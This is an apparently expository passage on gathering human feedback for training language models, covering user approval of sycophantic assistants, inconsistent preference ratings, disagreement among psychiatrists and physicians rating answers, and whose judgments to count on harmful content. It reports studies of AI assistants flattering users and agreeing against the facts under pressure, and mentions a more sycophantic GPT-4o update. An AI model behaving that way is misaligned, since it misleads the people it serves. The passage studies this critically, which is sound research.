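To find out whether users reward more flattery than they already get, researchers need to compare a sycophantic assistant with an ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini by varying its standing instructions. The accuracy-first assistant had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change. The mildly sycophantic one had to affirm users first and raise concerns gently, while the strongly sycophantic one had to agree with them even against the facts. The baseline assistant received no special instructions.

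The instructions barely affected general knowledge, since all four assistants answered 53% to 54% of neutral exam questions correctly. The assistants differed when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. In another test, they judged the same conflict from both sides, and the researchers counted how often an assistant told each party they were not at fault.

Next, 200 people each talked with one of the assistants about three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated on a 5-point scale how satisfied they were with the conversation and how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint. The last two columns show how much higher each assistant scored than the accuracy-first one, adjusted for the topic and participants' initial views.

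| Assistant | Correct answers after pressure | Sided with both parties | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

The accuracy-first assistant resisted pressure best and got the lowest ratings. Participants trusted it 0.52 points less than the baseline. But neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the baseline on satisfaction, respect or trust, and both scored slightly lower on satisfaction.

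Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the assistants. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference across all four assistants was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence may benefit someone who had been too sure, so a developer should not count it as harm just because people dislike it.

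A second group of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them using an assistant's feedback. People with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant had helped. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points in every group, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between groups. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, as 64% of participants described their English as advanced.

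These results qualify the claim that users reward flattery. The baseline was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral. Cheng and colleagues compared praise with condemnation, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirmation with answers that had the affirmation removed, so neither used an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The three studies are consistent if approval rises as an assistant moves from critical or neutral to about as agreeable as an ordinary chatbot, and then levels off. In that case, users would penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery.

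The leveling off is less certain than the rise. Each assistant had only about 50 raters, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed an advantage of 0.2 points, and training can amplify an advantage that small. The GPT-4o update became more sycophantic than the version it replaced. Even if extra flattery does not raise ratings, satisfaction ratings don't reveal it, because people were about as satisfied with the strongly sycophantic assistant as with the baseline.

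The study does not show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no agreed correct answer and the assistants gave their wrong answers in separate tests with simulated users. People may also have disliked the accuracy-first assistant's manner, since its instructions told it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are some evidence against this explanation, because a warmer style made no significant difference to how people rated the quality of the advice, though friendly wording is not the same as tactful disagreement. A better test would add an assistant that disagrees warmly and one that agrees curtly. If people liked the one that disagrees warmly as much as the baseline, developers could make an assistant that is both accurate and well liked.

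### Whether there is a preference to record

The studies above assume that a rating reflects something the user thinks or feels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference at all. They sort responses into four categories:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to enter something. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
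- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. One person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.
- A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for example when people don't read carefully. One person scored an answer that merely repeated the question 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
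- A genuine preference reflects someone's values or tastes, and usually survives a change of day or wording.

Developers can use four tests to check whether a person's ratings are consistent. They can show the same item again later, which detects non-attitudes, or reword it without changing its meaning, which detects constructed preferences. They can show two answers in the opposite order, which detects people who choose by position. They can also check whether someone takes a similar stand on different items that involve the same value. None of these tests detects when people interpret "helpful" differently from one another but each person's interpretation stays the same, so developers still have to ask them what they were judging.

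In the PRISM feedback data, researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. The researchers also found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, but only 65 of the 136 had both identical prompts and identical answers. In the others, people may have liked one answer better.

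The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that the two requests in each of three pairs meant the same thing, yet 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The errors nearly canceled out in two of the pairs, with average scores of 48.2 and 49.3 for one and 6.2 for both versions of the other. The third pair, which asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, averaged 79.6 and 64.7. The change in wording shifted those scores in one direction, so collecting more ratings would not remove the error.

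When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistent raters are unreliable, training on the usual majority labels would make a model too permissive.

However, the filter did not use repeated items. It divided the variation in a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 supposedly indicates weak or absent preferences. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the requests range from harmless to serious, and would give the same scores next month. If this rater's scores are similarly spread in other themes, the ratio is about 1. Another rater who scores all five requests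 90, but varies in other themes, has a ratio of 0. The filter would discard the first rater, who has thought harder about the differences between the requests, and keep the second.

The 18.6% therefore measures how much the labels depend on who supplies them, not how many labels were wrong. The filter may also have raised the harm scores by favoring people who condemn everything in a theme, if they outnumber people who excuse everything in it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A better filter would use repeated items, which most preference datasets lack.

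### Collecting ratings that can serve as labels

Developers should ask about a named effect instead of relying on a thumbs-up. For the woman who quarreled with her sister, the questions might be:

| What the label should record | Question | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How much did you like this answer? | At once |
| Present feeling | Do you feel better or worse than before you asked? | At once |
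| New information | Did the answer raise anything you had not considered? | At once |
| Outcome | Have you and your sister spoken since? | A month later |
| Benefit in hindsight | Was following the advice good for you? | A month later |

Few people give feedback unless someone asks. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contained feedback, often as vague as "wrong". In the paper's own experiment, 20 people gave more frequent and more useful feedback when the interface helped them express it. Asking a random sample of users is also better than waiting for volunteers, who may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

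How long developers should wait before asking users again depends on the effect they are measuring. A day may be enough to find out whether an email got a reply, but a family quarrel needs weeks. Developers should ask what happened before asking for an opinion, because people who have acted on advice have a reason to defend it. To estimate the benefit of candor, developers can give more candid answers to a random group of users and compare outcomes. If 60% of the users who got candid answers are back on speaking terms after a month, compared with 50% of the others, candor helped about one person in ten. But many people won't reply. Even in the paid three-week study, about 16% of people with an assistant did not complete all 12 conversations.

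Developers can estimate how much of the data is guesswork by repeating some items. Suppose they show people the same two answers a week later in the opposite order, and 80% choose the same answer again. If everyone either has a firm preference or guesses, 40% of the choices are guesses, because half of all guesses match by luck. If 80% of the people with firm preferences favor answer A, only 68% of all recorded choices will favor it (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%). Under the usual preference formula (Bradley-Terry), A's lead in the reward model then shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. Random guesses don't change which answer wins, but guesses can change it if people who are guessing tend to pick the longer answer.

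Developers should record satisfaction and benefit separately, and should not let a gain in one make up for a loss in the other. Satisfaction is worth measuring because people may stop using an assistant they find disrespectful, and because satisfaction is most of the benefit of a bedtime story. For advice about a sister or a medicine, developers should use satisfaction to judge the manner of an answer and later outcomes to judge the advice. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good. Developers can apply a rule like that more easily if they have already decided which later outcomes would count as a problem.

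## Using experts' ratings of language model answers

Experts can catch some problems as soon as they read an answer, whereas later outcomes take weeks to collect and users can't report errors they never discover. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose, foresee that two drugs will interact badly, and judge whether the advice meets the profession's own standards.

Laypeople often miss such errors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site, and four physicians judged 44% of the answers to be of low accuracy. Laypeople who didn't know the source rated these low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as those from the site's doctors, and were inclined to follow the advice. The low-accuracy category was broad, and included answers that one physician accepted and the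 other three marked "maybe". Laypeople also rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, so they may have noticed some of the difference in quality between the accurate and low-accuracy AI answers.

Experts also have biases. In the same study, they rated AI answers higher when they didn't know the source, so developers should hide the source from experts too.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

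Expert ratings would be easy to use as labels if experts agreed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether three psychiatrists did. The researchers wrote messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists practiced with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then independently rated all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them.

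The psychiatrists scored eight factors from 1 to 5. A 5 was always the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm meant that the psychiatrist foresaw no harm. The table shows the ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
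| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An ICC of 0.087 means real differences between the answers account for only about 9% of the variation in scores. All eight figures are well below 0.40, the usual minimum for "fair" reliability. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm also had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two.

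The ICCs are low partly because the answers were fairly similar and, judging by the average harm scores, few were dangerous. The psychiatrists would probably have reached higher ICCs if the set had included some terrible answers. But developers of recent models mostly choose between answers that are all reasonably good, so the low figures are relevant to them.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of an answer typically fell from their average. The distance was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. They single out suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, though the distance was also 0.60 for answers to people with hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, and each figure comes from only 36 answers.

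In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good answer. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient toward safe answers that did little good. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the person would close the chat. C thought about how people from different cultures would receive the same words. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

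Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training or discussion would not resolve such differences, because each psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view. That is probably true of some of them, but the boundaries scale itself seems to have caused part of the disagreement. On that scale, a 2 means that the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means that it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but doesn't say that it comes from an AI fits neither description. If the psychiatrists had answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether each answer included a reminder that it came from an AI and whether it recommended a doctor, they would probably have agreed almost completely. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but that dispute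 is much narrower than one would infer from the ICC of 0.087.

On the paper's own scale, C's high harm scores mean that C saw the least danger of the three experts, although the researchers interpret them as a sign that C saw the most. C apparently found the answers safe but professionally inadequate. Because C was the strictest of the three on empathy and the most lenient on harm, a developer couldn't correct for C's strictness by adding the same amount to all of C's scores.

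The researchers fairly describe their study as an existence proof. It shows that three qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much, but not how often psychiatrists do. All three trained in the United States. They rated replies to invented messages, with no follow-up questions, and B said that colleagues might be imagining a different patient. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from psychiatrists being inconsistent in their own scoring. B also remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response", and experts' ability to predict outcomes is limited. A said psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy.

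### What a reward model learns from the average

Jafari and colleagues argue that reward models trained on such ratings would inherit the problem, though they didn't train one. Some of the effects follow from averaging the scores. If the psychiatrists give one answer scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another 5, 3 and 1, both average 3. The reward model then learns to treat an answer that everyone finds mediocre the same as an answer that one expert considers excellent and another considers dangerous.

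Averaging can also leave an expert with almost no influence. C gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries, which lowers nearly all the averages by a similar amount. If A and B give one answer 4 and 4 and another 5 and 4, the averages with C's 2 are 3.3 and 3.7, so the second answer wins, as it would without C. A and B therefore decide almost the whole ranking. Training on these averages would do little to make the language model start reminding people that it is an AI, even though C was the psychiatrist who felt most strongly about boundaries.

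If only one expert rates each answer, which is cheaper, C has more influence, but the effect depends partly on which answers C happens to rate. C usually gives a 2 to an answer that A would give a 4. If C rates most of the longer answers, the reward model will learn to give long answers lower scores on boundaries.

Recruiting more experts solves only part of this problem. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 25 psychiatrists for the average boundaries score to reach a reliability of 0.70, assuming they differed from one another as these three did. That would give a stable estimate of what psychiatrists think on average, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot ought to give the reminder.

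### Scoring rubrics written by physicians

Many developers now ask physicians to write specific criteria for a good answer instead of rating answers on general scales. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a parent asking about a baby's fever, a physician might give 8 points for asking the baby's age and −9 for recommending aspirin, so an answer that did both would score −1. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, so developers can score new answers without asking the physicians again.

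Physicians still don't always agree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 of the physicians, using 34 criteria that applied to many conversations. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce disagreement in about 35% of cases, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

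The physician's identity accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in judgments, whereas the three psychiatrists differed greatly. Specific yes-or-no criteria probably leave less room for general strictness. The 2.4% also reflects only how strict or lenient each physician is overall. A physician who is strict about emergencies and lenient about tone would add to the 82% of the variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains. That 82% also includes physicians' own inconsistency, which Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure because no physician judged the same case twice.

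Most usefully, they found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked important details or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving experts complete cases, though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Complete cases are also less realistic, because real users leave out details that a good chatbot has to ask for.

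Newer rubrics go through more review. For *HealthBench Professional*, a successor built on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, three or more physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases. This should catch misreadings and careless criteria. But agreement after discussion doesn't show that physicians would have agreed independently, and Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion may produce conformity.

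Using a model to apply the rubric adds another source of error. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best model for each set of clinical cases agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other on three of the five sets, but no model did so on all five. On one set, GPT-5 gave scores 15 points below the physicians'. The Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses two models to grade answers on 30 yes-or-no criteria per case: GPT-5.1 and a small model trained on physicians' decisions. GPT-5.1 passes fewer answers than the small model. Developers should therefore compare a model grader with physicians on each kind of case before relying on it.

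### Clinician panels on sensitive conversations

Developers also ask panels of clinicians to help with conversations where a mistake could be especially harmful. Six months after overruling its expert testers' unease about GPT-4o, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. OpenAI wrote guides to desirable and undesirable behavior in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, and had outside experts review its definitions. Clinicians wrote ideal answers, analyzed ChatGPT's responses and rated their safety.

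Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations. They rated 39% to 52% fewer responses as undesirable for an updated GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, depending on the subject. Two clinicians rating the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's announcement gives only this raw agreement, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many responses were undesirable. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. The clinicians' overall judgment that the new model is better is more reliable than any one of their labels, because it is based on hundreds of responses.

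*PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that talk to patients, measures agreement more leniently, counting two clinicians as agreeing if their scores are within one point. The table compares the published figures.

| Source | What counts as agreement | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench | Same verdict on whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% |
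| OpenAI | Same verdict on whether a response is desirable | 71–77% |
| *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* | Agreement in scoring, by set of cases | 67–92% |
| *PatientAgentBench* | Scores within one point, by quality rated | 63–93% |

None of these percentages is corrected for chance. On a five-point scale, two people choosing at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so 63%, the low end of the last range, is poor agreement. As of late 2026, physicians' criteria and panels are an established part of testing medical AI, but there is no standard way to report how well the physicians agreed.

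### When clinicians and laypeople rate the same answers

Clinicians and laypeople often agree about tone. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to questions from an online counseling forum. Both groups found the AI answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, which pooled earlier studies, also found that patients, clinicians and third parties all rated AI answers considerably more empathic than physicians' answers.

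The agreement is not universal. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026), 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals rated answers to questions that young people had sent to a public advice service. The young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than the service's answers. The health professionals had no strong preference, and often found the answers too detailed or lacking in empathy. They worked for the service, so they may have favored its style. In a Croatian study, *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots*, people with mental health disorders were more satisfied with psychiatrists' answers, so healthy volunteers may be a poor substitute for patients.

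People can also like an answer without trusting its source. In Wang and colleagues' study, 74% of participants said they would rather get help from a human therapist, despite their ratings. The therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for more than general information, often because they worried about incorrect or harmful content.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians and laypeople judge accuracy differently, but it is weaker than it first appears. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The physicians found clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least harmful, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. But the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, and the laypeople rated trustworthiness,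 practicality and ease of understanding, so the two sets of ratings may not conflict. The models may really have been equally easy to understand, for example. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that the physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, so training on the physicians' ratings alone could make answers less useful to patients.

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim on weaker evidence. Clinicians rated AI answers about hormone disorders highest for quality and empathy, while laypeople were most satisfied with AI answers about the heart. But the laypeople's satisfaction scores for these two topics were 4.00 and 4.09 out of 5, a difference well within the margin of error. Their preference for AI answers (3.96) over clinicians' replies (3.05)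 is much clearer, though it may partly reflect length, because the AI answers averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' replies 254.

These studies provide little evidence about harmful answers. Wang and colleagues checked all the answers beforehand to make sure none were harmful, and Skjuve and colleagues left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse to protect young participants. Skjuve and colleagues also removed statements such as "As an AI, I cannot provide a diagnosis" to hide the answers' source, so nobody could rate the reminders that psychiatrist C wanted. Shekar and colleagues' study remains the most direct evidence that laypeople miss errors, but it used an older model. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings, so laypeople now have fewer such errors to miss.

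Users may not notice an improvement in safety either. OpenAI later tested summaries meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, and users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them. This suggests that the summaries don't make everyday answers less satisfying, but it can't show whether they help in a crisis.

A fairer comparison would ask both groups the same questions about answers that include some known errors, and would involve people with experience of the problem. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a design closer to this, in which people who had disclosed experiences such as self-harm or partner violence rated AI responses to their own accounts. They can judge whether a response accurately reflected their situation, and clinicians can separately judge whether it missed a sign of danger.

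### Piloting the questions with a few experts

Before paying for thousands of expert labels, developers should run a small pilot with at least three experts who differ in training and outlook. With only two, nobody can tell from a disagreement which expert is unusual. In the HealthBench data, 94% of cases were rated by only two physicians.

A pilot might use 60 answers, including 10 with errors that the developers inserted. The experts should first write down what they consider a good answer, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, and then rate the answers without discussing them or knowing their source. Two weeks later, they should rate 15 of the answers again.

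The developers should calculate agreement separately for each question, along with each expert's average score. A single overall figure would hide that the psychiatrists agreed much more about active listening than about boundaries. The developers should also leave out the ten planted errors when calculating agreement, because obviously bad answers raise it. Those ten show whether the experts catch mistakes, and the repeated answers show how much each expert's ratings of the same answer vary. With so few answers, the figures will be rough but good enough to reveal a question with an ICC near 0.1.

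Next, the developers should interview the experts about the ten or so answers with the widest gaps. It helps to ask what would have to change in an answer for the expert to give it a colleague's score. The right remedy depends on the reason for the gap:

| What the interviews reveal | What to do |
|---|---|
| The experts imagined different patients | Add the missing details to the case |
| They understood the question differently | Rewrite the question |
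| One score combines several judgments | Split it into separate labels |
| They disagree about a medical fact | Check the evidence or ask a specialist |
| They apply different standards | Record each expert's label and the standard behind it |

For the boundaries score, the developers could ask the experts whether the answer says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it offers a diagnosis. If the experts agree on all three, whoever is responsible for the chatbot can decide whether to require the reminder, and the labels will be usable either way. The developers should then test the new questions on fresh answers, because experts who have just discussed the old answers will remember what their colleagues said.

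Experts will still disagree on some answers, and developers can use that disagreement. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognize how urgent a medical problem is, and it separates the cases on which physicians agree from the ambiguous ones. On the ambiguous cases, it compares a model's uncertainty with the physicians' instead of marking one answer correct. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should behave more conservatively, or involve a human, on subjects that divide experts. Involving a human is the safer suggestion, because the experts also disagree about what counts as conservative. One expert may find a cautious answer to a suicidal person good enough, while another considers it a failure if the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

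## Deciding which affected people to ask and how to count them

Affected people disagree with one another, as experts do. The person using a language model is also often not the person its answer harms. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a joke about a colleague's accent, gives the joke a thumbs-up and posts it in a group chat at work. The colleague feels humiliated. Someone else in the chat winces but keeps quiet, and a policy specialist at the chatbot company later reviews the conversation.

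| Person | What they can report | What they can only guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | What he meant, and whether he liked the joke | How it felt to receive it |
| Target | How much it hurt | What the sender meant |
| Bystander | Whether it made them want to leave the chat | How much it hurt the target |
| Policy specialist | Whether it broke the company's rules | What it did to anyone in the chat |

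When a user sends a model's joke about someone's accent, a developer who trains only on users' ratings learns only what the sender thought of it. Asking the person the joke targets is better, but another person with the same accent might have laughed. The developer therefore has to decide which other people to ask and how much each answer should count.

### How much ratings depend on who gives them

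In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate how toxic they found 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five agreed on only 15% of the comments, partly because the researchers had picked many borderline ones. The table shows how some of the raters' traits changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding other traits constant. The last column applies each change to someone who would otherwise call 30% of comments toxic.

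| Rater | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen toxic content online | 0.78 | 25% |

Having been a target of toxic content shifts people's ratings of comments in one direction, and having seen such content shifts them in the other, so bystanders are a poor substitute for targets. But the comments covered many subjects, so the figures measure how readily people call comments toxic in general, not how they judge attacks on their own group.

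Goyal, Rosen and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They recruited three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which were chosen because they mentioned one of the two groups. On average the pools barely differed. The odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower in the "neither" pool than in the LGBTQ pool, and not clearly different from those in the African American pool.

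But on about 12% of comments, the average rating in each of the two identity pools differed from the "neither" pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions, so they mostly canceled out. Some were due to chance. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two pools of five people with identical views would differ by a point or more about 5% of the time. Better evidence that identity matters is that 71% of the disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched.

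Outsiders can see more harm in a post than members of the targeted group do, or less. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked three members of a group and three outsiders whether each of 6,822 posts would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but they tended to miss harm in posts about Asian people. The posts were machine-written, so the rates may differ on a real forum. By contrast, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports a mild tendency for people to rate hate against their own group as worse than outsiders do. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by shifting them all by the same amount.

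Bystanders' ratings also depend on whose reaction they are asked about. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4, once for how harmful they found the image themselves and once for how harmful other people would find it. White raters averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.15 for others, and Black raters averaged 1.20 and 1.35. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found a smaller gap between the two ratings among non-White raters, and suggests that they may be more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often depict them. If so, non-White raters were partly answering as targets, while White raters were more often imagining someone else's reaction.

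### Most of the variation is within groups

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalyzed eight collections of safety ratings. On average, age, gender and ethnicity together explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, and their cultural region also explained about 5%. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that setting an existing toxicity classifier's threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting it for each person improved accuracy by 86%. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that demographic and psychological traits interact in shaping people's ratings of harm, so knowing only that a rater is a woman, for example, reveals little about her ratings.

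Group membership can still be decisive for particular items. When one comment said that the Roman Catholic Church should "wise up", none of the eight raters from countries with more secular values found it offensive, but all five from countries with more traditional values did. (Both sets of countries scored high on self-expression.) Saakyan and colleagues divided the world's countries into four such groups and estimated that about 10% of items would count as unsafe in exactly one of them. The estimate is rough because their formula can flag an item on three votes out of three in one group and one out of three in another. A stricter threshold cuts the figure to about 3%.

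A trust-and-safety expert can disagree with most other people about what is unsafe. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans of varied backgrounds each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A trust-and-safety expert also labeled each conversation, and other experts checked the label. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert found the conversation unsafe in 30% of them, and only the crowd's majority did in the other 4%.

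This could mean that ordinary people miss dangers, or that experts enforce rules other people don't care about. Majority voting also exaggerates the difference. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters considered unsafe is labeled safe, even though those 45 agreed with the expert. Because the researchers published every vote, a developer can check how often that happened.

### Predicting what the targeted group would say

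Raters from the targeted group are often scarce. If 2% of raters share the colleague's background and five people rate each message, nine messages in ten will have no rater from her group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, fill the gap with predictions:

1. They train a language model on Kumar and colleagues' ratings. The input is a comment and a short description of one rater, covering traits such as age, race and religion, and experiences online. The output is that person's rating, from 0 to 4.
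2. They train a second model, on other data, to name the groups that a text targets. For the joke about the accent, it might output "immigrants".
3. Given a new text, the second model names the group, and the first predicts how raters who belong to it would score the text.
4. If the group's predicted average is far from the majority's, a moderator can review the text. A wide spread within the group is also a reason for review.

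The first model's typical error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59 points on a five-step scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. That is an improvement, but the error is still large. The second model identified exactly the right groups for 58% of 100 test comments, and at least some of them for 81%. When it identifies the wrong group, the first model predicts the opinions of the wrong people.

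### Letting the developer choose a jury

*Jury Learning* also predicts individual ratings, but the developer decides whose predicted ratings count. The developer gives each of 12 jury seats a description, such as "Black woman" or "conservative man". For each seat, the program randomly picks a rater from the data who matches the description. It then predicts how all 12 would rate a comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, so a few odd picks have little effect. The developer can also vary the seats by subject, for example by giving women more seats for comments about women.

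On the same five-step scale, a standard model's predictions differed from individuals' ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each rater's own past ratings reduced it to 0.61. This is another sign that people differ more as individuals than as members of groups, and a good reason to fill the seats with particular people instead of a typical member of each group.

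When 16 content moderators designed juries, they chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data would have supplied. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Some of those reversals may have come from the jury program itself, which predicts and combines ratings differently from the classifier. Running the same program with a jury that matched the original raters would give a fairer comparison.

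### When the majority and the targeted group disagree

Suppose 100 people judge two messages, and 10 of them share the colleague's background. The first message is the joke about her accent, which 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90 call abusive. In the second, a friend with the same accent teases her using a word that outsiders consider a slur. Only 2 of the 10 call this message abusive, but 63 of the other 90 do.

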